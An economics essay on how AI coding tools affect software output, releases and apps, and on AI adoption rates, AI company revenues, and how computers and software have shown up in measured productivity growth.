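Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to ship a product, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and reaching customers. If coding becomes ten times faster, a 100-day project takes 73 days, with 3 for coding and 70 for everything else, so the project is 1.37 times faster overall. If coding took no time, the project would still take 70 days.

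| Coding's share of the time | Coding 2× faster | Coding 10× faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18× | 1.37× | 1.43× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.67× | 3.57× | 5× |

Brooks used the same arithmetic in 1986. It shows how one step can speed up exponentially while the whole process does not. If coding speed doubled every year and coding began as 30% of the work, the whole process would be 1.18 times as fast after one year, 1.29 after two and 1.36 after three, but never more than 1.43. Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies, using shares of spending instead of shares of time.

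The formula treats the other 70 days as fixed, but in practice they can change. Faster coding produces more code to review, which adds time. AI can also save time by taking over some of the testing and reviewing.

### From code to releases

Early experiments disagreed about whether AI sped up even coding. In METR's randomized trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to a summary by the blogger Dubach, although the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. METR's follow-up in February 2026 did not produce a reliable new figure, which METR blamed on selection effects, according to the software contractor Uvik Software. A trial that may forbid AI understates the gain if the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI stay out of it. The 19% figure therefore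 applies to the tools of early 2025, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a much larger study, covering more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

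They distinguished three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the programmer supervises. Autonomous agents accept a task and return a pull request. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Its last column adds the effects of all three generations.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools together |
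|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by as much as 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The release figure excludes autonomous agents because their contribution to releases could not be isolated in the data.

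Both numbers are averages of each developer's percentage change, and the least active developers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, so total output grew by less than the average. Some people also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which may inflate the estimates. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23% more commits, which would be about a fifth of the gain from interactive agents. The release estimates come from a much smaller group, because most developers had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among users of Anthropic's Claude Code but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex.

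Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

G = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output initially rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra code has limited use without more human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

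With these values, a 228% rise in lines of code becomes a 54% rise in files, a 30% rise in commits and a 9.1% rise in releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.4%, yet interactive agents raised them by 20%. In the model, that can happen only if agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The model is very simple, and its two parameters are based on a few averages, but the comparison suggests that better tools are moving the bottleneck closer to the finished product.

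### Who reviews the code?

A company can also deliberately try to relieve the bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit staff spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most companies should expect.

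Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues attribute only part of that increase, a factor of 1.46, to AI, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and then kept growing with use. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools gave smaller gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that builds over time, but its true size remains uncertain.

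The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features roughly doubled, so the developers did not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

Reviewers could not keep up, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The firm closed the gap mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments, and the share of pull requests that received a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review.

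Quality did not visibly suffer at the firm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written pull requests were no more likely to lead to a quick bug fix than to a new feature. These coarse checks would miss code that works today but is hard to change in three years. If the fall in human review proves harmless, the firm has removed much of one bottleneck, but otherwise it has postponed some of the work.

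The gain was also uneven and increasingly expensive. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This matters because many large organizations depend on old code. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. That spending is still small compared with a programmer's salary, but nobody measured how much the extra pull requests were worth to customers.

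### How much code AI writes

AI companies and their customers often report the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in late 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, according to Dubach. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both figures are self-reported and depend on how each company counts code that AI drafts and a programmer then rewrites.

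An independent estimate is lower. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. That figure covers ordinary GitHub users, who had less reason to use AI heavily than the staff of an AI company.

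The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled "AI-created" by the end of the study, and output per developer had doubled. If AI had taken over 90% of the developers' work, output could by Amdahl's law have risen up to tenfold. But people still had to decide what to request, check the results and fix what was wrong.

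### A port in eleven days

Some projects consist almost entirely of coding, so faster coding can lead to finished software sooner. One example is Jarred Sumner's AI-assisted port of Bun, his program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write or read closely.

A port re-creates an existing program in another programming language or for another kind of system. Developers don't have to work out what the program should do, because they can copy the old version's behavior and run the same tests on both versions. If coding is 95% of such a project, making coding a hundred times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of about 17. In the earlier example, where coding was 30% of the work, the same improvement would speed up the project by a factor of only 1.42.

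Bun is also a favourable case because Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought it in December 2025, so Sumner probably had better access to them than most programmers do. The port also shows more about the cost of software than about its usefulness, since a faithful port mostly gives users a program they already had. Still, organizations put off a lot of work like this because it is tedious and expensive, and AI could make much of it affordable if they have good tests for their old programs.

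### More apps, few extra downloads

The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that new apps on Apple's App Store peaked at about 890,000 in 2016 and fell to 420,000 in 2022, according to Digital Trends' *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store*. Programming tools improved throughout those years, so the number of new apps evidently depends on what developers hope to earn as well as on how hard the code is to write.

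The count then rose to nearly 600,000 in 2025. About 560,000 more arrived in the first six months of 2026, roughly twice as many as in the same months of 2025. Appfigures, which counts differently, puts the 2025 total at 557,000 in *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025). Both counts show a clear break from the earlier decline. The likely cause is "vibe coding", in which people describe an app to an AI system that writes the program.

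Downloads have barely responded. The table combines Sensor Tower's App Store estimates with its figures for both major mobile platforms, from its *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) and GameDev Reports' *Sensor Tower*.

| Measure | Growth in 2025 | First half of 2026, on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| New apps, App Store | 30% | About 100% |
| Downloads, App Store | 3% | 2% |
| Downloads, App Store and Google Play | 0.8% | – |
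| Total hours in apps, iOS and Android | 3.8% | – |
| Daily hours in apps per user | 1.1% | – |

App downloads were already flat before the surge. The 2025 total of 149 billion only just passed the previous high, set in 2023, according to EMARKETER's *The app economy shifts from growth to extraction*.

These totals include old apps, so they could hide a shift towards new ones. Demirer and colleagues checked this by following each month's new apps for three months after launch. Monthly launches on the App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Launches on Google Play recovered modestly from a long decline, and those on the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser extensions, more than doubled from their 2023 level. But total early use of the new apps did not increase in any of the three stores. On the App Store, where use was measured by ratings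 as a proxy, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that consumers cannot have gained much, even from niche apps that suit a few people better. The share of new apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, but the number that did so may still have risen. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, reports that launches in the first quarter of 2026 were 84% higher than a year before. On those figures, about 23% more apps would have found a small audience, though the periods do not match exactly and ten ratings is a low bar.

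It is also unclear why most of the new apps attract so few people. They may be poor, or users may never find them among so many others. Spending longer on an app does not necessarily bring it more users. Digital Trends describes a Chicago engineer who had never made an app before and used AI to publish two. The first took seven weeks and attracted 1,300 downloads, while the second took about one week and attracted 20,000. These statistics also exclude programs that people build only for their own use.

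### How much more software do people need?

Software use may be limited by people's attention rather than by the supply of apps. In *How Much More Software Do We Really Need?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) describes an entrepreneur who told employees to spend as much on AI tokens as they earned, but could not explain what the tokens were producing. Smith saw few new features from the big software companies and had heard of only one good new app. He suggests that software as we know it may be a mature industry, like steelmaking. His main argument, as the economist Brad DeLong summarizes it, is that almost everyone who might use consumer apps already does, for about as many hours as they can spare, so a new app mostly takes time from an old one.

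The data support the point about time. The average user already spends 3.6 hours a day in apps, nearly half of it on social media, and at 1.1% growth a year that total would take 63 years to double. The writer Jasmine Sun also observes that "most people's problems are not software-shaped" (quoted in Willison, 2026), so people who could now create any app they liked often cannot think of one.

But hours of use are a poor measure of value. A map that saves a driver twenty minutes may need only one minute of attention. In-app purchases grew by 10.6% in 2025, much faster than time in apps, although higher prices or more aggressive selling could explain some of that growth. New kinds of software can also still attract users. According to 9to5Mac, time spent with AI assistants rose by 426% in a year, which made them the tenth-largest category of app.

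The venture capital firm a16z argues that the world needs "vastly more software, not less". It invests in software companies, so it has a financial interest in this view, but the argument does not depend on people spending more hours on phone apps. In DeLong's summary, Smith himself expects much more from robots and from businesses that reorganize their work around AI. A program that schedules deliveries, checks invoices or guides a machine can be valuable without anyone looking at it. Demand for such programs depends on what they save or produce. Steel similarly made cars and skyscrapers possible long after people had enough rails.

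There is much less evidence about this kind of software. Demirer and colleagues did not cover programs that businesses buy or build for internal use, and He and colleagues counted pull requests without measuring their value. Companies already pay AI developers tens of billions of dollars a year, but that spending shows only what they hope to gain. Smith quotes Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, who said he could not yet connect the company's heavy use of AI with more useful features for customers. Robots add a slower step because a factory has to build each one, while copying an app costs almost nothing.

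## How fast businesses and users take up AI

Finished software affects the economy only once people use it. Economists call the spread of a new technology through a population *diffusion*, and it usually follows an S-curve. A few people try the technology, others copy them, and growth slows as fewer people remain who might still adopt it. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

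N is the number of adopters at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − N/K). While N is a small fraction of K, this rate is almost equal to r, so growth is close to exponential whatever the ceiling.

Suppose two technologies are each used by 0.1% of firms, and the number of firms using each one at first doubles about once a year. One technology suits only a tenth of firms, while the other suits all of them.

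| Year | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.39% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| 8 | 7.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 51% |
| 12 | 9.8% | 80% |

After four years the two adoption curves differ by 0.2 percentage points, a gap few business surveys could detect, yet one will eventually reach ten times as many firms as the other. The lower ceiling becomes visible only when growth slows, around year six. Even then the slowdown may have another cause, such as a recession or the end of a burst of publicity.

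### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University call such comparisons misleading in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, because social networks are of little use until a person's friends join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently had only about 200 million users a year later. They think the people who would try any much-discussed product had already tried it.

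Growth in ChatGPT's weekly users did slow, but the total was still far from its ceiling. In November 2026, OpenAI told investors that about 100 million customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, paid for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, about six times the earlier figure. The number has therefore doubled roughly once a year, although the counts may not all define a user the same way.

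The world has a little over eight billion people, so ChatGPT's weekly users can double fewer than three more times. At the recent growth rate, they would reach that limit around 2030, so growth has to slow before then.

### Firms and workers in the United States

The US Census Bureau has regularly asked businesses about AI since September 2023. At first it asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it widened the question to cover use "in any of its business functions", so a manufacturer that used AI only in its accounts department could answer yes.

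*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, measured with the old survey question, grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. This implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. By the end of the year, the share was about 18% under the new question. The technology writer Dror Poleg, who charts the series, warns against attributing all of this jump to growth in adoption. The effect of the wording varied by industry, with the reported share rising by 159% in manufacturing and by 47% in professional services.

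Under the new question, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper reported by TechInformed (2026). A rise from 18% to 21% in half a year equals growth of about 36% a year, which is slower than before in percentage terms but faster in percentage points. The two questions cover different uses of AI, so neither comparison shows whether adoption has sped up or slowed down.

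Firms' plans have become a better guide to short-term AI adoption. In 2023, their survey answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

Other surveys give very different numbers. The next table combines Allen's figures with an employee-weighted share from the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) and an estimate of working hours from an Economist article that Mint (2026) republished.

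| What the survey measures | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 18% | December 2025 |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025–January 2026 |
| Workers at firms that use AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use it every day | 12% | November 2025 |
| Working hours that involve generative AI | 5.7% | Mid-2025 |

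Survey estimates of AI adoption range from 6% to 78%, so a writer can make adoption sound slow or fast by choosing which one to cite. Allen attributes most of the spread to what each survey counts. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. He adds that senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

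### Users and hours

The number of users can level off while total use keeps climbing, because

total use = number of users × average use per user

In late 2024, about 31% of American workers used generative AI for work, and it was involved in 4.1% of all working hours. If users worked average hours, AI was involved in about 13% of their time, or about five hours of a 40-hour week. By mid-2025 the share of hours had risen by 39%, while the share of workers using AI took a full year to rise by about 31%, so the average user was probably using it more. Even if no more workers adopted AI, total use would double if each user's time with it rose from five hours a week to ten.

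Estimates of the share of work hours in which people use AI are rough. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, gives a range of 0.5% to 3.5%. Hours also become a worse measure as people use agents, since a worker can spend ten minutes describing a task that takes an agent all afternoon.

Few firms can yet see an effect on their results. Mint cites a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and others, in which nine out of ten senior managers reported no measurable improvement in labor productivity. Managers who cannot measure a productivity gain probably cannot attribute much profit to AI either. The tools may still be useful. If AI made people 30% more productive during 5.7% of their hours, output would rise by only 1.7%, which is easy to miss among a firm's normal fluctuations.

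### Revenue

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than the number of users. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The next table compares Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 with OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
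| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | About 12 times | Nearly 3 times |
| Annual rate (quarter × 4) | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Source | Filing with the US securities regulator | Unnamed person |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also reports that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

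*Run rates*, which scale up recent sales to a full year, are even less reliable. OpenAI told investors that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, while another report put it at $70 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Two months later, it was still about $50 billion, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A forecast that extrapolated the third quarter's growth would already have been too high.

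Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A logistic curve fitted to its three quarterly revenue figures for 2026 levels off at just under $20 billion a quarter, 15% above the latest figure. If third-quarter revenue had been $25 billion instead of $17 billion, the ceiling would have been about $80 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, unpopular models and perhaps the season, and expects growth to pick up again. One quarter is too little evidence to tell whether the slowdown will last.

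Much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic's *net revenue retention*, which compares what the same customers spend at two dates, was about 900%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its revenue over the preceding twelve months was about 13 times as high as a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all customers, about two-thirds of the increase came from customers Anthropic already had. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in a quarter when its number of paying customers increased only slightly.

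### Why revenue is a poor measure of benefit

A company's contribution to GDP is its *value added*, the value of what it sells minus the goods and services it buys from other firms to produce it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. If it bought all of that from other firms, its value added was at most $7.4 billion. The other $8.9 billion became revenue for cloud companies, which had themselves paid for chips. Adding up revenue across the AI industry therefore counts the same dollar several times.

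AI also replaces other spending. If a bank pays $1 million for AI, and its customer service and other costs stay the same, the AI company's sales rise but total output does not.

Benefits to users can be much larger or smaller than revenue. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing for it, so its sales don't reflect whatever they gain. Price cuts help customers but reduce revenue. Anthropic's lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter. Companies can also spend heavily on AI without a visible benefit, as Uber did.

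### Extrapolating the trend

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace, more than five times as much as a year earlier. If AI revenue started at $100 billion and tripled each year, it would be growing considerably more slowly than that.

| Years from now | Annual revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.1 trillion |
| 1 | $0.3 trillion |
| 2 | $0.9 trillion |
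| 3 | $2.7 trillion |
| 4 | $8.1 trillion |
| 4.3 | $11 trillion |

That last figure is about a tenth of today's world output, and on the same trend AI revenue would equal all of it roughly two years later. So either growth slows within a few years or the economy changes so much that spending on this scale becomes possible, and the extrapolation cannot show which will happen.

Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used a similar trend, the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, to estimate when AI could do all remote work (jobs that people can do from home). These jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. Erdil multiplied this by four to get about $30 trillion, then reduced it to $20 trillion because remote work is rarer in most other countries. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years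 if it kept growing exponentially.

Erdil does not expect it to keep growing that fast. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by roughly $20 billion every quarter, which is linear growth. He also cites internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since.

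Erdil therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He expects full automation of remote work in about twenty years, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He also doubts that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress much before then.

If the same slowdown applied to the $100 billion example, revenue would take about fifteen years to pass $11 trillion, instead of a little over four. If revenue kept adding the same dollar amount per year as during its first doubling, reaching that level would take almost seventy years, so the forecast depends far more on how growth slows than on its current rate.

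Erdil said he would be surprised if AI revenue continued to at least double every year for eight years. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has so far grown much faster than that, but the data covers only the beginning of those eight years.

His $20 trillion threshold is also questionable because it assumes that buyers would pay about as much for AI as they now pay workers. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, revenue would reach only $2 trillion, which would happen more than three years sooner on his trend without a slowdown. But Nvidia's revenue could also pass any threshold too early, because customers buy chips in the hope of future demand.

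### What sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. They distinguish four stages, each with its own limit on speed: developers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, individuals start using the products, and organizations and laws adapt.

People can be slow to use an AI capability even after it is on sale. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That single product update removed most of the delay, but changes to organizations usually take much longer.

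When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they became only slightly more efficient. A steam engine had driven all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners had arranged the machines around it. Electric motors made that layout unnecessary, but the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories. Similarly, much of the improvement in American productivity in the 1990s came from retailers that used computers to reorganize deliveries and stock.

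Reorganization also requires complementary investment, which is spending on the training, records and new procedures that make a technology useful. A firm can subscribe to a language model in an afternoon, but it may need years to clean up its customer records and decide which employees may act on the model's answers. OpenAI now sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use AI, which suggests that customers often need more than a capable model.

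Liability slows adoption where mistakes can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in The Deep View, say organizations still use decades-old statistical methods to predict crime and insurance risks, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation. An American Medical Association survey found that the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Doctors used AI more widely for tasks such as transcribing notes, where mistakes are easier to catch.

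The economist Eli Dourado argues that regulation and politics will prevent AI from transforming several of the largest industries. Land-use rules hold back housing, and permits delay new power plants and transport projects. For medicine, he cites an estimate that the cost of clinical trials rose from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. He thinks AI could transform entertainment and news, but the media account for only about 2% of world output. Even if AI doubled the value of everything the media produced, world output would see a one-time rise of about 2%.

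Dourado's argument is strongest where the law requires a wait. If a city takes five years to approve a building, a faster architect saves little time. But part of the cost of a clinical trial is paperwork, finding patients and analyzing results, all of which AI might make cheaper. He also picks industries with unusually high barriers. Finance and professional services are also large industries, and about 30% and 33% of their firms, respectively, already used AI at the end of 2025, well above the national average.

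### Can AI help install itself?

Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to buy new equipment. Households needed a computer and an internet connection to go online, and there were few websites at first. People can use AI on the phones and computers they already own, and developers can release a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this difference but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people and organizations still change their habits as slowly as before.

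AI might also help businesses reorganize their work to use it. An agent can move records between old systems, write the code that connects them and explain a new procedure to staff. Electric motors could not help redesign the factories that adopted them. Suppose that adopting an earlier technology took thirty years, with five for buying equipment and twenty-five for reorganizing work. If AI removed only the time for buying equipment, adoption would take twenty-five years. If it also halved the time for reorganizing, adoption would take twelve and a half.

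In programming, where there is little evidence, He and colleagues found a clear gain in output only in newer code repositories, which is discouraging for old organizations. The trading firm Citadel Securities argues more broadly that even if AI systems improve themselves, companies do not automatically adopt them at an accelerating rate. Its analysis appears in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026).

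A slow start does not show that AI will follow the same path as electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes it like past technologies. The two logistic curves at the start of this section show why early data cannot settle the question.

New firms may avoid the delay because they have no old procedures to change. Allen cites research that found a jump in new AI-related businesses in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and studies that found that younger firms actively use AI. How fast AI spreads would then depend on how fast such firms win customers from established ones. A new insurer can build its claims process around AI from the start, but it still needs a license, capital and people willing to leave their current insurer.

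## What computers and software have added to measured productivity

American businesses spent decades adopting computers before they began adopting AI, so economists have a long record to study. They divide growth among its sources with *growth accounting*, a method that Robert Solow of MIT set out in 1957. It depends on one rule:

contribution to growth = share of income × growth rate

If computers account for 1% of all income and the stock of computers grows by 30% a year, computers add 0.3 percentage points to annual output growth. This calculation uses the income share to measure how much an extra computer adds to output, which assumes that competitive firms buy computers until the last one only just pays for itself.

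For output per hour, or labor productivity, only growth in capital per hour worked matters. In the version that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, use,

growth of output per hour = Σ αⱼ × (growth of capital j − growth of hours) + α_L × growth of labor quality + TFP growth

Here αⱼ is the income share of one type of capital, such as hardware or software, and α_L is labor's share. Labor quality rises when workers become more skilled or experienced. TFP growth is whatever remains.

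The rule partly explains the contrast between chips and incomes. If the stock of computers grows by 30% every year and its share of income stays at 1%, computers add 0.3 percentage points to economic growth every year. Exponential growth in computing then produces steady economic growth. For economic growth to accelerate, either computing's share of income or its own growth rate has to rise.

### The Solow paradox and the surge

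Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, and then about half as fast for two decades. Firms bought more and more computers throughout the slowdown. Robert Solow wrote in a 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

Oliner and Sichel (1994) argued that computers and software were too small a part of the capital stock to raise total output much. They expected that share to stay small, so rapid growth in purchases would probably not cause a big pickup in growth by itself. Soon afterwards, productivity growth doubled. Their later work with David Byrne breaks down what happened. Each information technology (IT) row below combines the extra equipment firms used with the efficiency gains of the industry that made it.

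| Percentage points per year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Computer hardware | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Software | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Communication equipment | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Semiconductors | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| All IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| TFP growth in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

By this accounting, IT contributed half of all productivity growth in the years that puzzled Solow. Total growth was low because TFP in the rest of the economy had almost stopped growing. From 1974 to 2012, the IT contributions add up to about 42% more output per hour, of which software alone accounts for about 10%. Americans would have lost less than that without computers, since firms would have invested the money in something else.

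Software's contribution rose during the surge, then fell almost to its old level, with no upward trend over four decades. It was steadier than hardware's contribution and overtook it after 2004.

IT accounts for 0.73 points of the 1.5-point acceleration after 1995. Most of the rest came from TFP outside the IT industries, and growth accounting can't identify the cause. Retailers that reorganized their deliveries around computers would raise TFP there, but so would improvements unrelated to computers.

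John Fernald, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that productivity growth slowed before the recession that began in late 2007, and that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that made IT or used it heavily. He interpreted this as a return to normal after a decade of exceptional gains. If he is right, computers caused more of the surge than the IT rows indicate, but they raised the *level* of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate.

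Byrne and colleagues expected output per hour to grow by about 1.8% a year, with a reasonable chance that growth would return to its average since 1889, 2¼%. Growth from 2007 to 2019 was 1.5% a year. They also cite Chad Syverson's point that, after a long delay, electrification brought roughly a decade of fast productivity growth, followed by a slowdown and then a second acceleration. That pattern is a reason to be cautious about declaring a technology exhausted.

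### Why falling prices left a small mark

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) cites an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year from the 1980s onward. At that rate, capacity multiplies by about 9,400 in twenty years. If prices had stayed the same, spending on computing would have grown just as fast and soon exceeded the whole economy.

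Computing's price fell as its quantity grew, which limited the growth of its share of spending. In an economy that grows by 5% a year in dollars, computing keeps a constant share if its quantity grows by 58% a year and its price falls by 34%. IT as a whole followed a similar pattern. Jones shows that its share of US value added has moved between roughly 3% and 4.5% since 1985, which he attributes to rapid price declines.

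An industry that makes up 4% of value added and whose real output grows 20% a year adds 0.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth. If its share had risen to 20%, the same growth would have added four points, enough to triple the usual American growth rate. The share stayed small because buyers used much more computing as its price fell but could not substitute it for most other things they needed.

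### Adjusting prices for quality

Statisticians estimate the quantity of computers by dividing spending by a price index, so an error in the index causes an error in measured output. Suppose a new $1,000 laptop is twice as fast as the $1,000 laptop it replaces. The listed price has not changed, but buyers get more for their money.

The simplest remedy is the matched-model method, which compares the price of the same model at two dates and ignores models sold at only one of them. A *hedonic* index uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for each feature:

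ln(price) = a + b₁ × ln(speed) + b₂ × ln(memory) + … + d(year)

The term d(year) measures how prices change when features stay the same. For example, a new laptop might cost $1,000, the same as an older model did, but be twice as fast. If doubling the speed adds 30% to a laptop's price in any given year, the new laptop would have cost $1,300 when the older model was sold, so its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 23%.

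The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP, has used hedonic prices for computers since 1985. In the late 1990s its computer price index fell by more than 20% a year, while its software index fell by only a few per cent. Software probably improved more slowly, but its index is also less reliable, because no feature of a program corresponds to processor speed and much software never has a market price, since firms write it for their own use.

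When the bureau began counting software as investment in 1999, it priced these in-house programs by their costs, mainly programmers' pay, and it priced custom software partly the same way. Under this method, if programmers become twice as fast and a firm halves its team, the firm's measured software output falls by half, even though it produces as much software as before. Gains from faster coding with AI could go unmeasured for the same reason, at least until the programs improve something the firm sells.

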